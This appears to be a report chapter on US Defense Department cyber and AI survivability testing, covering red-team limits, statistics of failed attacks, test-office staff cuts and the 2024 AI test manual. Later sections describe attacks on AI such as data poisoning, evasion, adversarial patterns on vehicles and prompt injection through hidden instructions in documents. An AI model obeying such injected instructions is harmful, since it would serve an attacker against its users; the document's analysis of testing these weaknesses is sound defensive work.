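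Some defenders also used application whitelisting, which allows only approved programs to run on a network. Attackers who had already gained a foothold could not expand it. Whitelisting should suit many weapons, because a fire-control computer needs to run far fewer programs than an office computer. But this result came from a network with its own defenders, and whitelisting might not work as well on a weapon with old software and no one monitoring it.

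Three years later, the operational test office's *Cyber Assessments* chapter for fiscal 2018 noted a growing number of cases in which the Army's main threat-simulation team needed more time to achieve its objectives. Better defenses could explain this, but the office did not give the number of cases, and the team still met or exceeded its objectives for portraying the threat in most events.

The team had also taken part in more than 200 events that year, and the office worried that demand for cyber experts was straining the supply. A team that was overstretched, had lost experienced members or had received harder targets might need more time even if the defenses had not improved. To separate these explanations, testers would need to attack the same system more than once, with similar skills, starting access and time.

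Even a real improvement may not last if it depends on particular people. The operational test office's *Cyber Assessments* chapter for fiscal 2019 described turnover among cyber defenders as chronically high. Crew members who learned to recognize an intrusion in one exercise may leave before the next. Design changes, such as encrypting a weapon's internal messages, do not depend on who is on duty.

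Better designs take a long time to show up in test results. GAO pointed out in 2018 that the new cyber requirements applied mainly to new programs, whose weapons might not reach operational testing for many years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time for a major program to deliver a capability had grown to more than 12 years. At that pace, a program that started in 2015, when the department added cyber attack to the survivability requirement, would deliver its first weapons in about 2027.

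## Limits of time, access, attackers and staff

From fiscal 2016 to 2024, the operational test office rated 40 systems survivable. That rating gives a commander less assurance than a passed firing test, because an enemy may have better tools and more time than the testers had, and does not need permission to attack.

In its 2018 report on weapon cybersecurity, GAO concluded that the Defense Department probably knew about only a small part of its weapons' vulnerabilities because its tests were limited. A test may therefore find few vulnerabilities because the weapon is secure or because the test was too limited to find more.

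### Days against months

Defense officials told GAO that most cyber assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks. In one case, outside events cut the test short, leaving the team only 41 hours with the system. The officials said a determined enemy could spend months or years on the same target. GAO also described the theft of millions of personnel files from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The intruders were in the agency's networks for at least 14 months, or roughly 10,000 hours.

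A tight schedule also leads testers to try the easiest or most effective way in, and once they find it, they have little reason to use their limited time looking for another. Their report therefore lists the faults that were quickest to find. Even if a program fixes all of them, an attacker with more time may find another way in. The operational test office told GAO that longer tests generally found more vulnerabilities, and the department had begun to run more of them.

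Some attacks can't be hurried. Suppose an intruder hides malicious software on a maintenance laptop that crews connect to an aircraft every six weeks. During a two-week test, crews may never connect the laptop, and the testers would record the attack as a failure even though it would have worked a month later.

The operational test office's main answer is *persistent cyber operations*, in which red teams stay on military networks for months. Its chapter on fiscal 2023, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, contrasts these operations with the usual exercise or test, which lasts one or two weeks. The extra time lets a team explore quietly, find weak points and get a foothold. The team can then gain more privileges, move to other parts of the network and wait for the right moment to do damage. When an exercise begins, the team hands its access to the red team playing the enemy, which can then start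 inside the network, as a well-prepared state attacker might.

One of these missions lasted about six months and supported two exercises in 2023, one at Indo-Pacific Command and one at Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies around the world. Three red teams worked in several regions and on the networks of many headquarters and subordinate units. The commands set the objectives, and real intelligence about cyber threats guided the choice of targets. In fiscal 2025, according to the operational test office's annual report, red teams used access from commands around the world to attack activities in other regions. A short test of one headquarters would probably not reveal that kind of weakness.

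The results from fiscal 2023 show why the extra time matters. Most of the commands and services that the office assessed defended the edge of their networks effectively, but defenses against someone already inside were often lacking. A brief test that ended at the edge would have looked like a success for the defenders, but the office considered a persistent adversary "highly likely" to get through any such perimeter eventually.

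Persistent operations reached seven commands in fiscal 2023, and the office planned to offer them to every command each year. In fiscal 2025 it listed six campaigns, five at commands and one with the Air Force. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that the office has reached its goal.

Persistent operations also mainly cover networks already in use. A missile in development may not yet be connected to any network where a red team could wait for months, so its program still depends on the scheduled test. Persistent operations become more useful after the missile is fielded, when a red team can check whether an attacker could reach it through the networks that support it.

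### Networks the testers could not touch

GAO learned of at least one weapon system that used its contractor's corporate network, which the test team was not allowed to attack. Parts of the system's networks and data were also proprietary, so the service test agency could not fully assess its security. In another test, security concerns kept the team from attacking through classified networks. Several teams had only limited or simulated connections to outside systems.

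Each of these restrictions had practical reasons. A contractor's network may hold other customers' data, and a classified network may support a real operation. But an enemy could attack through those networks because they are valuable or poorly watched. If testers leave them out, the result applies only to the routes they were allowed to try.

The tests GAO reviewed also missed some types of attack. They generally did not target industrial control systems, which run machinery such as pumps and generators, or devices that cannot connect to the internet. They did not cover counterfeit parts either, so a weapon could withstand every attack in the plan and still contain a chip that someone had tampered with before delivery.

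The office has widened its testing since then. In fiscal 2025 it sponsored nine missions by *close access teams*, which test the physical security of buildings and show how an intruder who got inside could attack a network. The teams found weaknesses at several facilities that would allow a later cyberattack. The office has also recommended testing the supply chain and the "software factories" where developers build and update military programs.

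Other restrictions are harder to remove. The office reported in fiscal 2023 that the networks for commanding nuclear forces lacked the capacity to support operations and tests at the same time. It was paying for a virtual copy of some of the older systems for red teams to attack. In fiscal 2025 exercises, commands were still cautious about attacks that could interfere with training, but they allowed controlled attacks with limited effects.

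Even an approved test may use indirect evidence. In December 2024, the Navy completed the operational test of a new jamming pod for its electronic warfare aircraft. The operational test office judged the pod's cyber survivability from a supply chain analysis and developmental cyber tests. This followed the approved plan, and the office considered the test adequate, but someone who reads only the cyber verdict cannot tell whether it was based on an attack during a mission or on indirect evidence.

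Commercial clouds have made the old problem of contractor networks much bigger. The department is moving critical missions and classified data into data centers that private companies own and run. In its report on fiscal 2021, the office recommended renegotiating the contracts with these companies, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Two years later it reported that limited access to the companies' infrastructure had kept the department from independently assessing the clouds and the missions that depend on them. By then, both the department's cloud contracts and recent legislation required such assessments.

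Access seems to have improved somewhat. The operational test office's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 lists a plan for cloud testing, which Congress had ordered, as complete. The office also issued a report on Oracle's cloud that year. But the office's *2024 Annual Report* still describes testing in commercial clouds as a challenge.

In fiscal 2025 the office warned that cloud services were concentrating the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. If testers can examine each mission's software but not that infrastructure, several systems could pass their tests and then fail together.

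### A shortage of skilled attackers

The operational test office wants red teams to imitate more capable enemies than they did in the tests GAO reviewed, but it has reported for years that the teams lack the people and tools to do so.

In fiscal 2018, some red teams were having more trouble getting in, but the office still thought foreign adversaries were improving faster than the defenses, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. Three years later, the office described red teams as "stretched thin by high demand", Breaking Defense reported. They could not routinely imitate a sophisticated attack by a country with forces comparable to US forces. In fiscal 2022, the office again blamed persistent shortages of staff and resources.

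Its account of fiscal 2023 was bleaker. Red teams had lost many of their experienced and most expert members over several years, and the office expected replacing them to take many years and much more money. Private companies offered cyber experts better pay and opportunities. Commands also wanted more realistic exercises, which increased demand for these experts. The office warned that the shortage, if not remedied, would ultimately lead to critical weapons that were not survivable.

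As a partial substitute, the office borrows top experts from national laboratories, universities, industry and other red teams. In fiscal 2023 these experts supported cyber tests of the F-35 fighter, among other work, but demand for their help was also growing.

A red team's tools can limit a test as much as its people can. Antivirus software recognizes many hacking programs by their *signatures*, distinctive patterns in the code. If a red team reuses a familiar program, the defenders may catch it easily, even though they would miss a new one from a foreign intelligence service. In fiscal 2023 the office supported work on changing the signatures of red team tools. It also looked for ways to automate routine tasks so that experts could spend more time on difficult attacks.

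Test teams also often cannot fully imitate the most advanced adversaries, because intelligence about their methods is too highly classified. The validated threat in a test plan may therefore be weaker than the threat some intelligence analysts know about. Relaxing the classification rules could reveal how the United States learned of an enemy's methods, but keeping the rules means that troops may first face those methods in a war.

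Red teams also need skills specific to weapons. In fiscal 2023, relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio critically disrupted missions. The operational test office's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its report on fiscal 2025, calls for more expertise in systems that exchange vital data by radio and in networks with unusual protocols. It also mentions cloud systems and the use of AI in cyberattack and defense. A team without these skills will learn least about the parts of a weapon that an office computer doesn't have.

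Congress responded in Section 1507 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, which required the department to review its progress on earlier recommendations about red teams. The department also had to plan for enough capacity to meet current and expected demand, including funding, staff, infrastructure and training, according to GovWin IQ's *Key Defense Cybersecurity Provisions in the FY 2024 NDAA*, a summary for government contractors. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 1507*, an entry in an online archive of laws, adds that the operational test office must evaluate the plan's implementation every year from 2025 through 2031.

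In its report on fiscal 2025, the office listed the review and plan as complete but also asked for more red teams, test staff and training, so the plan had not ended the shortage. The annual evaluations may be more useful than the plan because they require the office to keep checking whether the people and money have arrived.

That year the office also found that red teams were having more difficulty getting into networks and staying there. As in fiscal 2018, the cause could have been better defenses, overstretched teams or both. The office gave some evidence for better defenses in fiscal 2023, when it said that commands almost always did better in the assessment that followed its recommendations.

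### What 30 failed attacks can prove

Suppose a red team tries to break into a system 30 times and fails every time. Assume, in the test's favor, that each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance of 30 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)³⁰.

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

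(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

Even if every attempt fails, the test cannot rule out a nearly 10 percent chance of success per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a rough estimate of this upper limit.

Now suppose the true chance is much lower, only 2 percent. A red team making 30 attempts would find nothing about 55 percent of the time. But an enemy might have 50 independent routes into the system, each with a 2 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

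1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

This system would probably pass its test, and the enemy would probably get in.

The same formulas apply to missiles. If all 30 shots in a firing test hit, the miss rate could still be nearly 10 percent. If the true miss rate is 2 percent, the chance of at least one miss in the next 50 shots is 64 percent. But a squadron cares mostly about the average result, which is only one miss in those 50 shots, and it could fire again. A network's defenders have to worry about the attacker's best result, because a single successful intrusion may give the attacker control of the whole system.

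Similar reassurance about the network would require a very large test. To keep the enemy's overall chance of success below 5 percent across 50 routes, the chance on each route would have to be about 0.1 percent or less. To show that with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to make about 2,900 independent attempts and fail every time. A team with two weeks could not make that many serious attempts.

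Even these calculations overstate how much the test shows, because real attempts are rarely independent. The same people make all 30, with the same training and tools. If nobody on the team knows how to attack an aircraft's data bus, every attempt that requires this skill will fail for the same reason, and the later failures add almost no information. If the 30 attempts try only five different ideas, the upper bound rises from about 10 percent to 45 percent.

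The bound also applies only to attempts like those the team made. A better-equipped enemy has a different chance of success, and the test produced no data on any route that was off-limits.

Dependence can also help the defenders. If all 50 routes rely on the same flaw, they will succeed or fail together, so the enemy's chance could be as low as 2 percent, and one repair might close every route. But an attacker can learn from a failed attempt and choose a better method for the next. The 64 percent figure therefore illustrates how small chances add up and is not an estimate for any actual weapon.

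Testers who report no successful attacks should say which routes they tried, how long they spent and which skills they lacked, because readers learn little from the number of failed attempts.

### How a result ages

A cyber test describes a system on a particular date. A good result can go out of date when the system changes or attackers learn something new.

Software updates are the most obvious change. An update may repair an old flaw, introduce a new one or open a connection that did not exist during the test. Updates can also outpace testing. In its report on fiscal 2025, the operational test office said the Navy had fielded five software configurations of its MQ-4C surveillance drone without operationally testing the drone's effectiveness or suitability with any of them. The office initially assessed the drone's cyber survivability in a classified report in May 2025, but that assessment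 may need revising as the software changes.

A test result can also become outdated even if the weapon does not change. Many weapons use commercial and open-source software, and a new flaw found in that software may give attackers a way into the weapons that use it.

AI is making this happen faster. In 2026, AI models have been finding flaws in widely used software far more quickly than people could before. Defenders can use them to find and repair weaknesses, but attackers can also use them to look for a way in. Weapons programs may be slow to benefit from the repairs, since engineers need to check that a change to a flight computer has not affected anything else. During that delay, a published repair can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is.

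An invented example gives a sense of the effect. Imagine a weapon with 40 pieces of outside software. Each month, each piece has a 0.1 percent chance that someone will discover a flaw that could be used against the weapon. If the discoveries are independent and the program makes no repairs, the chance of at least one such flaw after a year is

1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.38, or 38 percent.

If AI tools triple the monthly rate, the chance rises to 76 percent. A test result that would probably have stayed valid for a year would then probably be out of date within the year. Quick repairs would shorten the period of danger, but the system would then differ slightly from the one the team tested.

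Missile test results usually go out of date more slowly than cybersecurity results, and engineers can estimate some of the decline by firing old missiles from the stockpile. Testers have no comparable way to estimate when someone will discover a particular software flaw.

In its report on fiscal 2025, the operational test office recommended that programs keep collecting cyber data after weapons enter service, and that vulnerabilities be monitored continuously in new systems at the front and on allies' networks. Monitoring can detect a known flaw soon after it is published, but it cannot show what a skilled team could do by combining several minor flaws. Programs still need periodic attacks by red teams, and they must compete for the same scarce teams to get them.

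### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to eliminate redundant work and any functions the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth said an internal review had identified functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

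There is a reasonable case for looking for duplication, since for major programs the office analyzes data that the service test agencies have already analyzed. Slow fielding also leaves troops fighting with older weapons. In a speech that November, Hegseth said the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times.

But the second analysis is also the independent one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quoted former senior defense officials who thought the order could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight. In August 2026, members of the House and Senate armed services committees complained that the department had still provided no analysis to justify the cuts. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), they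 asked what studies had informed the order and who had calculated the savings. Congress had also told the testing office to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of a spending law for 2026, but the office had not done so by May.

GAO published its own audit on June 30, 2026. The audit gives the number of authorized civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
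|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for May 2025 add up to 89 instead of 126, perhaps because they omit units that the office abolished. The later columns add up to 30 and 45, so the office has regained some of the posts.

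The Cyber Assessment Program's staff has recovered almost completely, but the program deals mainly with commands and their networks. The *action officers* who assess individual weapons belong to the warfare areas, most of which are still much smaller than before. Cyber tests of new tanks or aircraft may therefore still receive less attention than they once did.

The office's shorter oversight list offsets only part of the loss of staff. It used to have about two programs for each authorized civilian post (265 programs and 126 posts), and now has nearly four (173 programs and 45 posts). This is a crude measure, since some posts are administrative and the figures exclude military staff and contractors.

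Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that this increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. They have an interest in defending their office, but they also know best which work they no longer have time to do. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and it identified no weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed because of the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, partly because undocumented faults leave little evidence.

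The order also ended contractor support, including help from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that manages the office's test data, so action officers lost access to the central collection of that data for about two months. The office also had less secure workspace, which made it harder to review classified tests. This was a particular problem for cyber work because so many of the findings are classified.

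The office also lost senior staff. The order eliminated its deputy directors, who had held a civilian rank roughly equal to that of a two-star general, and lower-ranking action officers added the deputies' duties to their own. GAO found that the higher rank had influenced how seriously the military services took the office. This could matter when the office has to argue for testing a network that program officials want to keep off-limits.

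Staff cuts also make it harder for the office to deal with the other limits on cyber testing. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 individual test plans and rejected one. It often attached conditions to its approvals, for example when a plan did not cover all the connected systems or all the relevant threats. Someone has to know a weapon well enough to notice that a plan omits a maintenance laptop or uses an attacker without the necessary skills. An officer with twice as many programs, some in an unfamiliar field, is more likely to miss such problems.

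GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether the office has enough authority over its own staffing. It also asked whether the law should require oversight of fast-track programs and whether the department needs its own store of test data. Congress had already required the department to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. As of June 2026, the office was still analyzing its workload and available staff.

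## Bringing AI into the same test rules, from 2023

The operational test office was already preparing to test AI when it lost much of its staff in 2025. It had given part of this work to the Cyber Assessment Program, whose red teams attack military networks during exercises. Companies made large advances in AI in fiscal 2023, and the program expected the combatant commands to start using the technology. The office then issued formal rules for testing AI in weapons in December 2024.

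### Preparations in fiscal 2023

The program's main partner was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's policy on responsible AI. National laboratories, universities and red teams also helped develop methods and tools for assessing AI, according to the operational test office's account of fiscal 2023.

The program started with a series of discussion-based tabletop exercises to develop good practices for later assessments, and it completed the first phase. The exercises were about a technology that the AI office had recommended, but the account does not identify it.

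Red teams also needed a place to practice and AI models to attack. The program arranged for a permanent test environment on the Joint Information Operations Range, a closed network for cyber tests and training. Because the environment is permanent, a team can return to the same model to try a new method. The program was also arranging to receive models still in development at the AI office, for trial assessments and for training red teams. Red teams need this training because someone who can break into a network does not necessarily know how to mislead a program that recognizes vehicles.

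The program developed some new attacks on AI that year, but it still listed its AI work as "preparations". It was also relying on red teams that were losing their most experienced members.

### What the AI manual covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, sets the rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The operational test office prepared it alongside several other manuals, including the survivability manual that absorbed the cyber test procedures. It covers systems on every acquisition pathway, including those in missile defense and highly classified programs. Testers judge whether the whole system is effective, suitable, survivable and, where it applies, lethal, rather than rating the AI separately.

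The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled, such as aerial photographs marked "truck" or "tank". It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The department planned to cover these once it had mature procedures for testing them.

Excluding generative AI was a reasonable place to start, since a tester can mark a vehicle label right or wrong, but two experts may disagree about whether a summary of an intelligence report is good enough. The manual is not entirely consistent, however, because it requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, which are mainly a problem of generative AI. It defines them as "generated content" that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

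The exclusion does not appear to exempt anything from testing. A weapon with a built-in chatbot would still come under the department's general test rules, but its testers would have to work out their own way to test the chatbot.

### Four sets of data

The manual is most detailed about data. Each program needs a plan that identifies four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
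| Training | Teach the model | Developers |
| Validation | Check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | Developers |
| Test | Find the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Evaluate how the model will perform in operations | Testers only |

A model can do well on pictures it has already seen without having learned to recognize new ones. The independent test set therefore must not contain any examples from the other three data sets, and the developers never receive it. It must include both familiar and new kinds of data, and allow for faulty inputs. For the hypothetical vehicle recognition program that learned mostly from desert pictures, the testers might add pictures taken in snow or through a fogged lens, and a blank frame from a broken camera.

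The cyber test has no equivalent of this secret test set. After a cooperative assessment, testers tell the program what they found so that engineers can fix it. If AI testers hand over the pictures a model got wrong, the developers can train on them, and the model may then recognize those pictures without getting better at similar ones. So AI testers have to decide how much to reveal about a failure. The manual calls for the independent test set to grow over time, which would help replace pictures developers have seen.

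The service test agency must also define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the place where troops will use the system. That comparison includes combinations of features, because a model might work in snow and at dusk separately but fail in snow at dusk.

With 10 types of vehicle, 6 camera angles, 5 kinds of weather and 4 times of day, there are 1,200 possible combinations (10 × 6 × 5 × 4). Ten pictures of each would make 12,000. Covering every *pair* of features at least once takes at least 60 pictures, because there are 60 pairings of vehicle and angle. But a test with so few pictures could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three features appear together. The manual leaves the choice to the testers and sets no minimum.

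### What the testers measure

A program's master plan must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For example, a model might search for missile launchers in 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show one. It might flag 100 photographs, 40 of them correctly.

- *Recall* is the share of launchers that it finds: 40 of 50, or 80 percent.
- *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct: 40 of 100, or 40 percent.
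- *Accuracy* is the share of all photographs that it classifies correctly. It is right about the 40 launchers and about 890 of the 950 other photographs, which makes 93 percent.

A model that never raised an alarm would be useless but 95 percent accurate, so reporting only accuracy could make a poor model look good. Whether recall or precision matters more depends on the mission. A model with low recall misses many launchers, which can then fire. Low precision means many false alarms, which waste analysts' time or, if nobody checks them, lead to missile strikes on the wrong vehicles.

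The manual makes testing the model by itself optional, but requires testers to evaluate it as part of the complete system. One reason is that engineers may have to compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, which can change how it behaves. Training also involves chance, so training twice on the same data can produce different models. Test plans must therefore record how often developers retrain a model, and whether they do so during the test.

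Testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, understand its decisions, and notice and respond when it behaves unexpectedly. They consider the department's five ethical principles for AI, under which it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Testers can check parts of governability directly, for example by trying to shut down a system that has started to misbehave, but it is less clear how they would test whether a system is responsible.

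### Attacks, access and retesting

The survivability part of the test must "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction." The manual's glossary defines *data poisoning* as manipulating the data used to train, validate or test a model, and *evasion* as deceiving a system so that it gives wrong results or fails to do its job.

The glossary's definitions of the other two named attacks are too broad to guide a tester. It defines *interrogation* as asking an AI system questions to get information or responses, and *extraction* as using AI techniques to retrieve specific information from data. Both definitions would cover an analyst's routine work. Security specialists normally use "extraction" to mean stealing a model or the data it learned from, but a test team that relied on the glossary could meet the requirement without attempting either kind of theft.

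Testers must also consider the larger attack surface that AI creates, including its data and sensors. An enemy might compromise the launcher model through the company that labels its photographs, without touching the drone that carries it.

The rules on access are stronger. Program managers must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and make the trained model available to the program's test working group. The testing organizations are to work with the program manager on contract terms that would give testers the model's learned parameters, the settings used in training and access to the developer's computing environment. Asking for all this in advance is useful because Navy cyber testers often had to wait for network diagrams that a vendor was not obliged to share. But access still depends on the contract, and an AI company may regard its model's parameters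 as its most valuable property.

The program manager must decide in advance what will trigger a new test after fielding. The master plan must list the measures that testers will need to recheck as sensors, data and threats change, and include a plan for monitoring the system. Testers are to help programs detect *data drift*, a change in the data a system receives, and to support safeguards such as returning to an earlier version of the model.

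A program manager could set the triggers too loosely. Suppose the launcher model needs a new test when its recall falls below 70 percent. To calculate recall in wartime, someone has to know how many launchers the model missed, and the enemy is trying to hide them. A trigger based on a visible change, such as the first snow or a new camera, would be easier to apply.

### The AI manual and the 2014 cyber memo

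| Question | Cyber memo (2014) | AI manual (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | A specialist assessment team, then a red team certified by the National Security Agency | Does not specify |
| How? | Open search for weaknesses, then an attack during a unit's mission | Named types of attack on AI |
| What data must testers collect? | A fixed list, including each technique's difficulty, starting point, time and success | Measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, with others chosen for each system |
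| How do they measure mission effect? | Loss in the system's usual performance measures, or an expert rating | They evaluate the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities, with no set measure |
| When do they retest? | After an assessment of the risk in each small software release | When triggers set in advance or monitoring call for it |
| What is mandatory? | Both phases, for systems under oversight with a two-way outside connection | The data plan, tests of the complete system and attacks on AI |

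Several of the gaps in the table are smaller in practice than they appear, because the AI manual adds to other rules, while Gilmore's 2014 memo set out the whole cyber procedure in one place. Testers using the AI manual must also follow the survivability manual, so they still have to try several levels of starting access and represent adversary actions that intelligence has validated.

The AI manual requires experts in AI and its data on the working group that plans the tests, but it does not require the red team that carries out the attacks to have those skills. A certified red team could break into the server that holds the launcher model but not know how to disguise a launcher from the model.

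The lack of a fixed list of data may cause more trouble. A cyber report that follows the memo lets a reader judge who else could have carried out the attack. If an AI report stated only that 30 percent of evasion attempts succeeded, a reader could not tell whether an ordinary enemy could do the same. The reader would also need to know whether the attackers had a copy of the model and how many times they could try an image before using it. The survivability manual covers attackers' starting access, but the department designed its categories for intruders, not for someone who hangs patterned netting over a launcher and has no access to the system.

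Some of the cyber measures also fit attacks on AI poorly. The time until defenders notice an intrusion, for example, means little when an attack involves no intrusion. But mission effect carries over well. Suppose the netting reduces the launcher model's recall from 80 to 40 percent. The unit may still find most of the launchers if analysts look at every photograph anyway, but it will miss 20 more of the 50 if they look only at photographs the model has flagged. The loss of recall is the same in both cases, so the testers have to run the mission to find out how much it matters.

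The AI manual is stricter than the memo in some respects. It covers AI-enabled systems across the department, including those not on the operational test office's oversight list, although the director rules on exceptions only for programs on the list. It also gives testers clearer rights to information. Neither document sets a pass mark. For AI, each program's own requirements determine how well the system must perform, and the department's experience with cyber shows that such requirements can be vague.

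### Guidebooks for developmental testing

Earlier testing has an advisory guidebook rather than a binding manual. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) recommends using developmental tests to shape both the system and its concept of employment, the plan for how troops will use it. If the launcher model often fails at dusk, engineers can retrain it, or the unit can have a person check every photograph taken at that hour. The guidebook also calls for testing *calibrated trust*, meaning whether people rely on the AI about as much as its performance justifies.

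Another guidebook, on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025), covers several methods that matter for systems that keep changing, including adversarial testing, continuous testing and *runtime assurance*, in which a separate safeguard monitors the system as it works and steps in if it goes outside safe limits. The guidebook also covers certification by task, so a drone, for example, might be approved to follow a road before it is approved to land on a ship.

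Cyber testing developed in much the same order. The binding manual for developmental tests came 12 years after the memo on operational tests. A program must now test the cyber defenses around its AI during development, but the instructions for early tests of the AI itself are largely nonbinding guidance.

It may be too soon for a stricter rule. The Department of War's developmental test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools are still emerging, and that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively. A manual that required today's methods could soon hold testers back.

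### Assessments and published results

By fiscal 2025 the Cyber Assessment Program listed AI among its assessments instead of its preparations, but much of the work described in the operational test office's annual report was still about how to assess AI. In October 2024 the program took part in an event with the Naval Surface Warfare Center at Crane that paired attacking and defending AI tools, to improve the department's ability to evaluate the cybersecurity of AI. It also hosted three working groups on the methods and tools that assessors and "counter-AI" red teams would need.

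The program's table shows a total of 72 activities for the year, one of which seems to involve AI. But demand was growing. Indo-Pacific Command, the AI office and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, wanted help with assessments in fiscal 2026.

Other testers are building simulated enemies that use AI. Some new electronic warfare systems use AI to recognize and counter an opponent's signals, and a simulator that repeats a fixed pattern would be too easy a test for them. *TETRA*, the operational test office's chapter on the group that supplies testers with threat intelligence, describes work on AI-driven threat models for testing such systems. These models could give AI testers a reference attacker, though only for electronic warfare.

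Few results are public. The annual report lists a completed report to the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems, but gives only its title. The office's totals for effective, suitable and survivable systems do not separate those that use AI. Some of the rated systems may well contain AI, but the totals do not show whether it helped or hurt their ratings.

The department has announced one AI test result, from a medical pilot outside the weapons test system. In January 2025 it reported that the pilot, run by the technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence, had found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases" in two uses of large language models, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). The models were used to summarize doctors' notes and to give medical advice through a chatbot. Fox wrote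 in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three models.

The pilot shows that the department can organize a large test of generative AI, which the weapons manual does not cover. Like a count of successful attack steps in a cyber test, the total of 800 problems depends on how many people looked and for how long. It also does not show how many of the problems would harm a patient.

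### Test rules and the push for speed in 2026

The AI manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with its original date and no changes. It may change soon, because the operational test office has promised to overhaul test policies and manuals. The department also told GAO in March that it planned to revise its weapons testing policies by the end of the year.

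Meanwhile, the department's leaders have made speed the priority. In January 2026 Hegseth sent senior leaders a new AI strategy. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy calls for vendor arrangements that would let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

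Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth described such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This argument has some merit. If a company replaces its model every few months, the results of a year-long test will apply to a version that nobody uses anymore, and troops may be in more danger without a useful tool than with an imperfect one.

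But 30 days is far less time than existing cyber tests require. The Navy's testers start planning one at least nine months ahead. The board cannot waive the operational test that the law requires for major programs, but the AI manual is department policy, so the board could presumably excuse a program from test attacks on its AI or from the independent test set.

The manual leaves out generative models, which are the models the department is adopting fastest. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven targeting platform, in its campaign against Iran that year. Claude helped generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May the department increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

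Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers, but object that the department has not built up its ability to evaluate models at the same pace. A presidential memorandum in June made the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars, but named no office to take charge of it and directed no funding to it. They also think rushed evaluation could defeat its own purpose, because operators who do not know when a model fails will learn not to trust it and work around it.

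New procedures would need staff to carry them out. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

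## Testing AI weaknesses that depend on an attacker

The Defense Department's AI manual requires testers to attack the AI in a weapon but does not specify who should attack or how skilled they should be. The obvious model is the two-phase cyber test of 2014, which rests on four assumptions: a certified team can stand in for the enemy, intelligence agencies can describe that enemy, testers can measure the harm to a mission, and engineers can repair a fault and have someone check the repair. Two kinds of AI weakness show how far these assumptions hold.

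### Altered inputs and hidden instructions

An *altered input* is something an enemy has changed so that a model misjudges it. The enemy may alter data, such as by slightly changing the pixels in an image, or a physical object, such as by putting a printed pattern on the roof of a truck. Ordinary camouflage hides a truck from people too, but an altered input exploits the patterns the model has learned, so a person may notice nothing odd. DARPA's *SABER*, a web page about a research program, dates the first demonstrations of altered inputs to 2014 or earlier.

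The other weakness affects language models. A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An enemy can therefore hide instructions in an email, web page or report that the model will process. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. In a *jailbreak*, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the model's rules.

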